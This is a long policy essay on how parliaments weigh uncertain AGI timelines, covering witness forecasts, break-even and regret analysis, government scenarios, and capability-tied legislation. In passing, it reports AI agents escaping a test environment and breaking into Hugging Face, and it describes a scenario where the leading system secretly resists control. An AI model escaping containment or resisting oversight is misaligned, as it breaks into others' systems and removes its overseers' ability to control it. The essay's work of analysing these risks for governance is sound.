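Sceptics also cited unnamed experts. In the Lords debate on 8 January, the Green peer Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle said that increasing numbers of experts think language models will never reach human-level intelligence unless AI is at least physically embodied. She may be right that more experts think this, but she gave the House no way to check.

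### Witnesses who gave a probability

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, asked directly for a probability. On 17 December 2025, Lord Murray of Blidworth asked two professors at American universities what AI would do over the next ten years and how certain they were. Their answers are in the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

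Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, said prediction markets put human-level capability between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition. He clearly defined this capability as AI that can do any useful work one would expect from an online employee at a computer. He thought a 90% chance was "reasonable". He also warned that deployment could come much later, as it did with video calls, which were technically possible in the 1970s but became common only with the iPhone.

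His answer has all four parts, but the 90% doesn't follow from the source. Forecasting sites usually display a median. If an easy definition of AGI has a median of 2027 and a harder one has a median of 2030, the forecasters think the harder version is as likely as not to arrive after 2030, so the two medians don't imply a 90% chance that AGI arrives between those years. Seven months after the hearing, the stronger AGI question on Metaculus had a median of October 2032, which means its users gave less than even odds of it arriving by 2030.

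Yampolskiy may have been giving his own opinion of the odds. It is also unclear what the 90% refers to, because he had just described human-level AI, then superintelligence, then unemployment on a scale never seen before. No member asked him which he meant, and Lord Murray next asked how to stop superintelligence.

The other witness, Ethan Mollick, who studies the effects of AI on work and education, would not give a precise prediction for superintelligence. He said he had no way of measuring the risk and recommended planning with scenarios "rather than picking certainties". As a warning about forecasts, he said that superforecasters had thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad unlikely and that insiders had given it only an 8% chance. He did rank his scenarios, judging it unlikely that progress would stop and more likely that AI would become very good at some work while remaining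 too weak at other work to replace people completely. He could not rule out a destructive superintelligence. The chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, called this "very honest and candid".

Another member, Sir Desmond Swayne, asked how concerned the witnesses were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven and Mollick said four or five. Yampolskiy later averaged the two scores to "around eight". Nobody can turn such a score into a probability, because it combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so someone who gives human extinction a 1% chance might reasonably answer ten.

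In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Members could have supported both, whichever professor's view of the future they accepted.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the leading companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He said his team thought this automation "could happen any year now", which is vague, but he also gave a personal guess of "about 50% chance by end of 2028" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). This guess specified an event, a date and a probability, although the event was the automation of AI research and not AGI.

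His estimate was out of date within six weeks, when his group published new forecasts. All its members expected a closely related milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 if nobody slows development. Because his testimony went beyond "any year now" and gave an estimate, readers can see roughly how far he has moved.

### Time left to act

Some of the most alarming figures legislators heard were estimates of the time left to prepare, rather than arrival dates. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the Lords debate of 8 January, feared that the UK might have only about five years to protect itself from superintelligence. Baroness Cass thought it might have less.

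Fairfax also said that companies were racing to build superintelligence despite the risks it poses to humanity, "possibly as early as 2030". It is unclear whether 2030 refers to the arrival of superintelligence or to the danger. He added that Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, but Fairfax gave no year for this. A listener could easily combine the two statements into a 10% to 25% chance of extinction by 2030, which Fairfax did not claim.

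He thanked an organisation called ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, who gave a similar warning, said she had used its briefings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

In Ottawa, Senator McPhedran asked how much time legislators had to act effectively. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a safety team at Anthropic, called the next two to six years "the biggest window". He expects people to coordinate better as the problem becomes clearer, then to lose influence as machines replace them, with the window falling in between. Separately, he said that AI is on track to match or beat people in almost all important economic and decision-making roles over the next decade.

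The two witnesses beside him were more urgent, for different reasons. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian non-profit on AI governance, thought that job losses were two to six years away but that AI systems were already escaping control. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said "the time to act is now" because existing systems make serious mistakes in areas such as health care and welfare benefits. Her argument doesn't depend on AGI, so the three witnesses' calls for urgent action did not amount to three forecasts that AGI is near.

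In a briefing to members of Congress in September 2026, Hinton gave humans "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to control AI, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, which drew on NBC News. This was an estimate of the time left to make AI safe. His forecast for the technology itself, which he had given the Canadian senators in February, was that AI would overtake people within 20 years. A reader who took both figures for arrival dates would wrongly conclude that he had brought his forecast forward by up to 19 years in seven months.

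How long lawmakers have to act depends on when the danger arrives and how long safeguards take. If uncontrollable AI were six years away, lawmakers would have one year to start on safeguards that took five years to build, or four years to start on ones that took two. The quotation from Hinton doesn't make clear whether lawmakers must begin or finish within a year. A deadline to finish would imply a much earlier danger.

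Hinton had probably also become more worried. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their controlled environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton compared the incident to a "little Chernobyl". Representative Ted Lieu, who has proposed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down dangerous systems, cited it as an example of how fast an imagined risk can become real, an argument that doesn't depend on an arrival date.

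### The Prime Minister and the Liaison Committee

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the other select committees. He quoted from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. In the letter, the institute says it believes, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

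The committee also heard that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". News agencies disagree about who made this judgement. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, attributes it to the letter, while the Associated Press, in a report carried by the American television station WSOC-TV, attributes it to Burnham. Both could be right if he was reading from the letter. The source matters because a technical institute's assessment should carry more weight than a politician's summary of it.

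"Highly uncertain" and "a lot closer" are compatible, because the first refers to whether AI will outrun human control and the second to progress towards self-improving AI, which could cause this. If the chance of self-improving AI within three years had risen from 2% to 10% since the summer, it would be fair to call it a lot closer, though it would still probably not arrive within that period. The phrase would fit a rise from 30% to 70% equally well, but a committee would want to respond very differently.

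Burnham's other phrase, "tipping point", was no more exact. The Associated Press quotes him as saying "we're at the tipping point", but in 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says that the world "is approaching" one. The headline of Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, includes "soon", but neither the two agencies nor his office quotes him using that word.

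The letter does seem to contain a date. According to the business site Inc. Russia, the institute warned that using AI to develop AI could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027, but admitted it did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, where the average researcher was directing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of AI work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Much of this evidence is the companies' own estimates. The institute also noted that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress.

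Neither the Reuters nor the Associated Press report mentions 2027 as a possible date for faster progress. That date would have been useful to the committee, because Burnham's main proposal was an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. If progress speeds up early that year, the summit will come many months later. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

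### Ten statements compared

| Speaker and audience | Event | Date | Probability | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, UK human rights committee, December 2025 | AI that can do any online employee's work | 2027–2030 | about 90% | unnamed prediction markets |
| Lord Fairfax, House of Lords, January 2026 | superintelligence, or the danger from it | "possibly as early as 2030" | none | none |
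| Narayan, written answer, January 2026 | AGI | none | none | none |
| Lord Leong, House of Lords, February 2026 | AI exceeding human capabilities | by 2030 | none | "some experts" |
| Lord Ranger, House of Lords, February 2026 | AGI | 2040–2045, "if at all" | none | "most experts" |
| Hinton, Canadian Senate, February 2026 | AI more intelligent than people | within 20 years | none | "most experts" |
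| Duvenaud, Canadian Senate, February 2026 | AI able to replace people in almost all important roles | within ten years | none | own judgement |
| Hinton, members of US Congress, September 2026 | end of the time left to control AI | "maybe a year" | none | none reported |
| Kokotajlo, US Senate, September 2026 | automation of AI research | end of 2028 | about 50% | own guess |
| Burnham, Liaison Committee, November 2026 | AI that improves itself without people | "a lot closer" | none | AI Security Institute |

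Only two of the ten statements include a probability, and both came from people who expect powerful AI soon. None of the three speakers who appealed to "some" or "most" experts named a survey. The predicted events also differ so much that sorting the table by date would not rank the speakers by how soon they expect AGI.

These statements are not a fair sample of what parliaments hear. They were easy to find because they are about timing and the speakers are prominent, and they all come from three English-speaking countries. Legislators elsewhere may hear different witnesses and may be better or worse at asking for a probability.

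Transcripts are also poor evidence of what members concluded. Senator Senior told the Canadian witnesses that she shared a colleague's "sheer terror", but she didn't say which of their dates she believed, if any. Nobody in the Lords challenged Baroness Berger's "couple of years", perhaps because members agreed with her, missed the change, or wanted to use the few minutes available for their own questions.

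## How to decide when the date is unknown

If one witness tells a committee to expect AGI in 2030 and another says the 2040s, the committee can ask which measures would be worth taking in either case. It may need to debate the date only for measures that depend on it.

### The break-even probability

Suppose AGI would cause a loss L if it arrived within a certain period, and a measure costing C would avert a share e of that loss. The expected benefit of the measure is the probability of arrival in that period multiplied by eL, so the measure is worth its cost when the probability is above C/(eL), its break-even probability.

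Suppose a committee has heard credible estimates from 5% to 50% for AGI within ten years, and must decide whether to fund a team of specialists who test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The team would cost £20 million and, if AGI arrived in that time, would prevent £1 billion of a £10 billion loss. The break-even probability is therefore £20 million divided by £1 billion, or 2%. Every estimate is higher than that, so the members can all vote for the team even though they disagree about how likely AGI is.

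The other measure is a fund for people who lose their jobs, which costs £2 billion and would avert £10 billion of a £40 billion loss. It breaks even if the chance of AGI is 20%. At 5%, the expected benefit is £500 million, for an expected net loss of £1.5 billion. At 50%, the expected benefit is £5 billion, for an expected net gain of £3 billion. The members can't avoid the argument about dates here, because whether the fund is worthwhile depends on which probability they accept.

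The cost is usually the most reliable input, because officials know roughly what staff and buildings cost. They have to guess the loss, because the event has never happened, and also the share of it that a measure would avert. If the testing team averted 1% of the loss instead of 10%, its break-even probability would rise from 2% to 20%, the same as the fund's. A mistake about effectiveness can therefore matter as much as the whole dispute over timing.

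Some measures also pay off without AGI. If the testing team saved £15 million by finding faults in ordinary software that the government buys, only £5 million of its cost would need to be justified by AGI, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.5%. If it saved £20 million, the team would be worth having even if AGI never came. People in policy call such measures "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both members of Congress, and outside experts discussed possible no-regrets actions to address the misuse, spread and loss of control of advanced AI.

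### Testing a plan against many futures

The break-even method still needs a range of probabilities. Robust decision making starts from the plan instead, and is meant for deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the model or the odds. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of using models to describe a single best-estimate future. In robust decision making, analysts run the models many times to see how a plan performs in a wide range of futures. Water planners have tested strategies against 24,000 futures.

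*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a method in which analysts propose a strategy, find the groups of futures in which it does badly, and work out what they would have to give up to protect against those futures. They can then change the strategy and test it again.

An invented example compares three strategies for supporting displaced workers across three possible arrival dates for AGI. The figures are total costs in billions of pounds, counting spending and the damage that the strategy fails to prevent. A strategy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest strategy for the same arrival date.

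| Strategy | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2036 | AGI after 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full scheme now | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for job losses | 30 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Design it now, expand it when job losses begin | 15 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

Designing the scheme now and expanding it later is the cheapest strategy in only one of the three futures, but it never costs over £5 billion more than the best one. The next step is to look for conditions in which this strategy fails. If the scheme takes two years to expand and the jobs disappear in one, its cost in the 2029 column might be £28 billion instead of £15 billion. Its largest regret would then be £18 billion, and building the full scheme now would be the safer choice. The committee can therefore ask officials to investigate how quickly the scheme could grow, instead of asking when AGI will arrive, which nobody can answer.

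Judging strategies by their largest regret ignores probability, so a future with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 60% chance. Whoever chooses the futures therefore has a lot of influence over which strategy looks best. Without the 2029 column, waiting has a largest regret of only £1 billion and is as good by this measure as designing the scheme now. Someone still has to judge whether 2029 is plausible enough to include.

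### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives UK government departments five ready-made scenarios for testing their policies. The office, which advises ministers on science, published the scenarios on 15 June 2026 after working with the AI Security Institute and the technology department.

The office built its 2026 scenarios using the method from an earlier set, which it had developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For the earlier set, they picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They removed those whose parts could not plausibly occur together, and from the remaining 13 the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 set, the office rewrote the evidence and the scenarios, and made job losses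 a separate factor because people might use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The other five factors are capability, access to AI models, security, adoption and cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Some consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | few job losses; cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks |
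| Open Frontier | the same | considerable job losses; attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | people stay involved in most tasks; many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | the same | unemployment at recession levels; profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | still higher unemployment; the leading system secretly resists control |

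AI progress doesn't stop in any of the five scenarios. Even in the two slow ones, AI is substantially more capable than it was in 2026 and writes nearly all code. If AGI only has to match people at most cognitive tasks, it exists by 2030 in three of the five, but that doesn't mean the office gives it a 60% chance. The experts chose the original set partly for variety, and the office says estimating how likely each scenario is falls outside the scope of its work. It does make some general forecasts, for example that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

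The scenarios also assume that the UK government takes no action, so that a department can add its own policy to each future and see what changes. The detailed narratives end in 2030, with only a few paragraphs on the years to 2040, so they are of limited use to someone planning pensions for the 2050s.

Scenarios with equally capable AI can be the most useful to compare. The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable systems, but attackers have the advantage only in Open Frontier, where good AI models are cheap and widely available. A cyber defence policy could therefore fail even if its designers had predicted AI's abilities perfectly.

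The invented fund for displaced workers can also be tested this way. In Transformation Economy, only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, income tax revenue falls, and welfare spending rises. A fund that relied on income tax would run short when the most people needed it. Its designers could find and correct this weakness without any view on when AGI will arrive.

Planners with little time may have to choose which scenarios to work on first. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, grew out of a one-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It urges governments to start at once on the most challenging scenarios because the security risks are large, the scenarios are becoming more plausible, and they could arrive soon. The last two reasons are judgements about probability,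 stated without figures.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has tried to find out how people make decisions when such a scenario seems to be happening. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants receive news of an AI crisis and agree on advice for the US president. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of individual participation. Each run lasts two hours, so about 13 people take part at a time.

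*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announced it had crossed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

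The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain an advantage over the others wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The participants also disagreed about what to fear, and agreeing on a date would not have settled that. People who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

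Participants repeatedly returned to the government's need to understand the most advanced AI, at home and abroad, and to judge technical claims about it quickly. This need doesn't depend on AGI being close, because a government has to check a company's claim to have built AGI even if the claim turns out to be false, and believing a false claim could do harm.

Other scenarios in the series concern narrower dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a mock committee of the president's senior security advisers recommended a response.

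Exercises like these give some evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis, but none that the crisis is likely, because the organisers tell the players that it has begun.

### Sorting policies and choosing triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on timing. Technical expertise within government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and international forums are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI may come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it probably won't. Governments that adopt policies that depend on timing should state the timeline they are assuming and plan to revisit it.

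Sarma and colleagues add that security measures should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for workers can wait for economic evidence, but preparation has to begin before the job losses, because governments need years to create retraining places, set aside money and design benefits that people keep when they change jobs.

Sarma and colleagues' advice on innovation is less convincing. They want governments to keep funding AI research and computing infrastructure whenever they expect AGI to arrive, because stopping and starting is expensive. But such funding could itself bring AGI forward, which somebody who fears an early arrival would see as a drawback. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep its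 long-term options open however AGI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a review or brings a measure into force. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off: an AI system completes several-week software projects by itself, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that were expected to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means even after it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

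The two recommendations are compatible if the trigger starts a review and leaves the decision to the reviewers. But if the trigger doesn't specify the success rate and who measures it, people will argue about whether it has been met. In March 2026, METR put the best measured 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A two-week project of 80 hours is five times as long, or 2.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, AI would reach that length at a 50% success rate around the end of 2026. A trigger that required a higher success rate would be met later.

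### Hedging towards an early date

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared for it. For example, suppose each doubling of the budget for early arrival would prevent £10 million of damage if AGI came within five years, and each doubling of the budget for later arrival would prevent £2 million if it came after that. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected benefit of each doubling is 0.2 × £10 million = £2 million for early arrival and 0.8 × £2 million = £1.6 million for later arrival. The best split is proportional to these benefits, so 2/3.6, or about 56%, of the money goes to preparing for early arrival, even though later arrival is four times as likely.

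The other 44% goes to the later dates. Ord thinks that governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that professionals who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival. Founding a research field or training students takes years to have an effect, but that effect can be large. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

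If AGI arrives later, it will also arrive in a less familiar world. Ord points out that by 2035 a crash might have eliminated today's leading AI companies, China might make better chips, and public opinion on AI might be much stronger. A policy designed around the companies and politicians of 2026 could be useless by then. An official hedging against both early and late arrival would therefore reserve the most specific measures for the next few years and choose broader ones, such as training technical staff, for the long run.

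### Whether large stakes can justify anything

If the estimated loss from a catastrophe is £100 trillion, a £1 billion measure that averts 1% of it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. If the estimated loss is ten times larger, the break-even probability falls to 0.01%. Hardly anyone can prove that the chance of catastrophe is lower than that, so the formula would justify almost any expense. Sarma and colleagues concede that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any level of precaution.

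It helps to compare measures with one another as well as with doing nothing. If a government has £1 billion to spend, a measure that averts 1% of the loss is better than one that averts 0.5%, whether the loss is £1 trillion or £100 trillion. The government can therefore rank measures by how well they work without knowing the size of the catastrophe.

It is often hard to tell whether a measure would help or harm. A strict rule might avert 1% of the loss, or it might add 1% by driving development to less careful companies. If the chance that it helps is 55% and the chance that it harms is 45%, the expected share averted is only 0.1%. If those chances are reversed, the rule makes things worse, and nobody has good enough evidence to tell which case is true. A committee can reasonably refuse to spend £1 billion on that basis, however large the stakes. The same doubt would be no reason to refuse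 the hypothetical testing team if there were good evidence that it worked, because a 2% chance of a £10 billion loss is enough to justify funding it.

### Mistakes that last

The drawbacks of early rules are easy to underrate beside a vivid catastrophe. Early rules can be hard to undo, and they may favour companies that are already large. If complying with a rule costs £2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with £20 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with £10 million. Sarma and colleagues add that barriers to openly shared models could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and that nobody can count the inventions that a rule stopped people from attempting.

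A partial remedy is to include the cost of reversal in the calculation. If there is an even chance that the government will have to dismantle the £2 billion fund, at a cost of £1 billion, the fund's expected cost rises to £2.5 billion and its break-even probability rises from 20% to 25%. This calculation favours measures that a government can easily reverse. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also supports giving policymakers the capacity to act early and at scale, with rules that respond quickly as conditions change. But rules may be less flexible than their designers intend, because companies that have paid to comply have a reason to resist changes that would help cheaper competitors.

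Delay can also do lasting damage. Companies build products and hire staff assuming that no rules are coming, which makes later rules more expensive. Ord expects that a government that waits until a crisis will have only "knee-jerk" responses left, which are more likely to contain the mistakes that critics of early action fear.

### The value of waiting

Waiting has value when it will bring useful information. Suppose the committee considering the £2 billion fund thinks the right estimate of the probability of AGI is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, an average of 27.5%. The fund would avert £10 billion of losses if AGI came, so setting it up now has an expected gain of £750 million (27.5% of £10 billion, minus the £2 billion cost). If the committee could learn the right estimate by waiting a year, it would set up the fund only if the estimate was 50%. Waiting would then give an even chance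 of a £3 billion gain, for an expected gain of £1.5 billion, twice that of setting up the fund now.

But AGI might arrive before the delayed fund is ready. Suppose this happens in 10% of the cases in which AGI arrives at all. The expected gain from waiting falls to £1.25 billion if the members learn the right estimate during the year, and to £475 million if they learn nothing and buy the fund anyway. Waiting is then better than buying now only if they have more than about a 35% chance of learning the right estimate during the year. If the delayed fund would be too late in 30% of cases, waiting is no better than buying now, even if they are certain to learn it.

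Ord doubts that the answer will come in time, but gives no separate evidence for this. He is probably right that the question won't be fully resolved by then, since people can't agree on whether AGI has already arrived. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because the members only need evidence that moves them clearly above or below 20%, and forecasts have moved by that much. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts considerably in a single update after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Another year of data on publicly released models should show whether the faster pace has spread beyond one company.

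A better argument for Ord's conclusion is that the members would get less warning if AGI is close than if it is far off. If it is decades away, they will learn this gradually as the years pass without it, and they will still have time to act. If it is two years away, they may not have enough time left to set up the fund once the evidence convinces them. The 10% in the example is an average, and it would be higher in the cases where the fund matters most.

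Whether to wait therefore depends on how long a measure takes to prepare. A government that could set up the fund in three months can watch the evidence for another year before deciding. If it needs four years, it would do better to pay for the design and the legislation now, perhaps £50 million of the £2 billion, and decide on the rest when it knows more.

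## What a parliament can prepare before the date is known

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. More than five years later, in August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

A law on advanced AI that took as long might come too late. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo gives AI that matches top human experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that.

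The table applies the AI Act's intervals to a law proposed in January 2027. The last two columns give the chance, to the nearest five percentage points, that the AI described in each forecast arrives before the law takes effect. This assumes the probability is spread evenly between the published points.

| Step | Time from proposal | Date for the new law | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | April 2032 | 25% | 55% |
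| First high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months | August 2033 | 30% | 65% |
| Remaining high-risk duties | 7 years 3 months | April 2034 | 35% | 65% |

The law would probably be in time under Ord's forecast but probably too late under Kokotajlo's. Both forecasts predate METR's November report on Anthropic. They are also for different events, so the gap between the columns is not purely a disagreement about speed.

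The AI Act is also a slow example, because it covers everything from chatbots to hiring software, 27 countries had to agree on it, and legislators added specific rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. One national parliament could pass a short bill in months, but it would still need a regulator, trained staff and working tests, which can take longer to set up than the bill takes to pass. Suppose the bill takes six months and a testing team takes two years to build. A parliament that starts both when it becomes alarmed waits two years for a working law, while one that already has the team waits six months.

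### Duties tied to measured capability

A parliament could write a law that names particular dangerous abilities and ties companies' duties to test results. If the law instead imposed duties on any company with "AGI", the dispute over definitions would move into the courts. A company could argue for years that its system did not qualify because, for example, it fell short on long-term memory.

Parliaments could start with a list from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments. *Extreme risks from AI*, its announcement of an online seminar for legislators, gives four areas of concern identified by independent experts: cyberattacks, including on nuclear command systems; help for non-experts who want biological or chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. An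 AI system could be dangerous in any of the first three ways and still be worse than people at most work.

A parliament can pass a law that depends on what an AI model can do instead of on a date. The law would name the ability, and a public body would choose the test and the threshold. Developers would have to test a model, or let outsiders test it, before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. A result above the threshold would bring further duties into force, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model. If no model reaches the threshold before 2050, companies will have paid for little more than the tests.

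Tests for dangerous models will make mistakes. If two out of 100 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 5% of harmless ones will flag, on average, 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged models will be dangerous. It would therefore make sense for a first positive result to lead to closer examination and temporary precautions rather than an immediate ban.

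The threshold also has to be within the range the test can measure. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they couldn't be used to tell whether a model had reached a threshold of 100 hours. Smaller parliaments may be able to borrow some of this work. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

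Legislators sometimes use computing power as a proxy for capability because it is much easier to measure. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can calculate that figure before it has finished the model. But Negele and colleagues estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with only about 4 × 10²², far below the threshold.

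### Updating a law, and letting it lapse

A delegated power lets a minister or regulator change a specified part of a law without passing a new law. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over the threshold for general-purpose models, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a change. If an update takes nine months, training efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.3 in that time, compared with a factor of 243 or more if legislators spent five years on a new act.

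Letting a minister change the threshold costs little money, but parliament gives up some control. A minister could raise the threshold to exempt a favoured company, or lower it enough to cover small firms that nobody intended to regulate. Parliament can limit the power to one named number, require the minister to publish the evidence for each change, and make the power expire after a few years.

A parliament could also let a change that makes the rule stricter take effect at once and lapse after 60 days unless members approve it, but require their approval before a change that relaxes the rule takes effect. This suits a parliament more worried about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one. A parliament with the opposite worry could reverse the two procedures.

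Review and expiry clauses deal with the risk that the whole law may rest on a mistaken forecast. A review clause requires someone to report on the law by a set date, but the law stays in force. An expiry clause ends the law on a set date unless parliament renews it.

Expiry clauses are most useful for measures that make sense only if AGI comes soon. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. By 2035 they may have backfired, because China will have had 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. By his account, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the restrictions but was thinking about shorter timelines. An expiry date would at least force a later government to decide whether the original reasoning still applied.

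Expiry clauses can also end a law that is still needed. If parliament must renew a law every two years and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the law has only a 51% chance of surviving three renewals. Opponents can end it by delaying the vote, even if they haven't won the argument. Companies may put off spending on compliance if they think the law will lapse. A parliament that wants a testing team for as long as companies are developing advanced AI should therefore give it a review clause, and save expiry clauses for restrictions whose justification depends on AGI arriving early.

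### What parliament gets to know

Companies hold most of the information that these instruments need. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four safeguards to the Liaison Committee, one of which would require developers to be open about risks and report incidents. Laws in Illinois and New York provide for audits and registration. Registration gives officials a list of companies to question, and an audit checks whether their answers are true.

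A count of incidents can mislead readers who don't know how it was compiled. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK notes that he gave no breakdown. There may have been more attacks, or victims may have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. If reports rise from 10 to 40 while the share of attacks that victims report rises from 10% to 40%, the number of attacks has stayed at 100.

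Capability reports are harder to get than incident reports because companies regard the abilities of unreleased models as secrets. But they matter more for a parliament trying to judge how close AGI is, since METR found signs of acceleration mainly in models that Anthropic had not released. Parliament could ask for a public summary every six months and a confidential version for a few members cleared to read it. The reports would take developers some staff time and create some risk of leaks. They would be worth having whatever the date of AGI, since members also need to know what current systems can do.

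A parliament needs someone who can read the reports critically. In an April 2026 motion, a committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) called on parliaments to give members and staff access to independent expertise (*Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence*, 2026). One way to do this is to have a technology assessment office, whose specialists answer to the legislature and not to ministers. The US Congress had one until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it.

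The European Parliament has proposed something similar for itself. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that includes a proposal for an "AI observatory". The unit would support committees, evaluate AI laws after they take effect and study how AI changes democratic processes. The proposal is "budget-neutral", so the observatory's staff would presumably have to come from other work. Evaluating a law already in force takes different skills from finding hidden assumptions in a forecast, so a parliament that wants to do both would have to hire people with each set of skills.

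Hiring also takes time. Ord recalls first meeting Allan Dafoe ten years before writing his essay, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance". Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. A parliament that starts recruiting during a crisis will compete with ministries and companies for the same few people.

A standing committee on AI would give these specialists a body to report to. AI affects health, defence, employment and policing, so without one each subject committee sees only part of it. The IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* says that, for this reason, most parliaments are still working out how to organise themselves. A permanent committee can also put the same questions to the same witnesses every year. If a witness says in 2026 that AGI is five years away and says the same in 2029, members will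 have the first answer on record.

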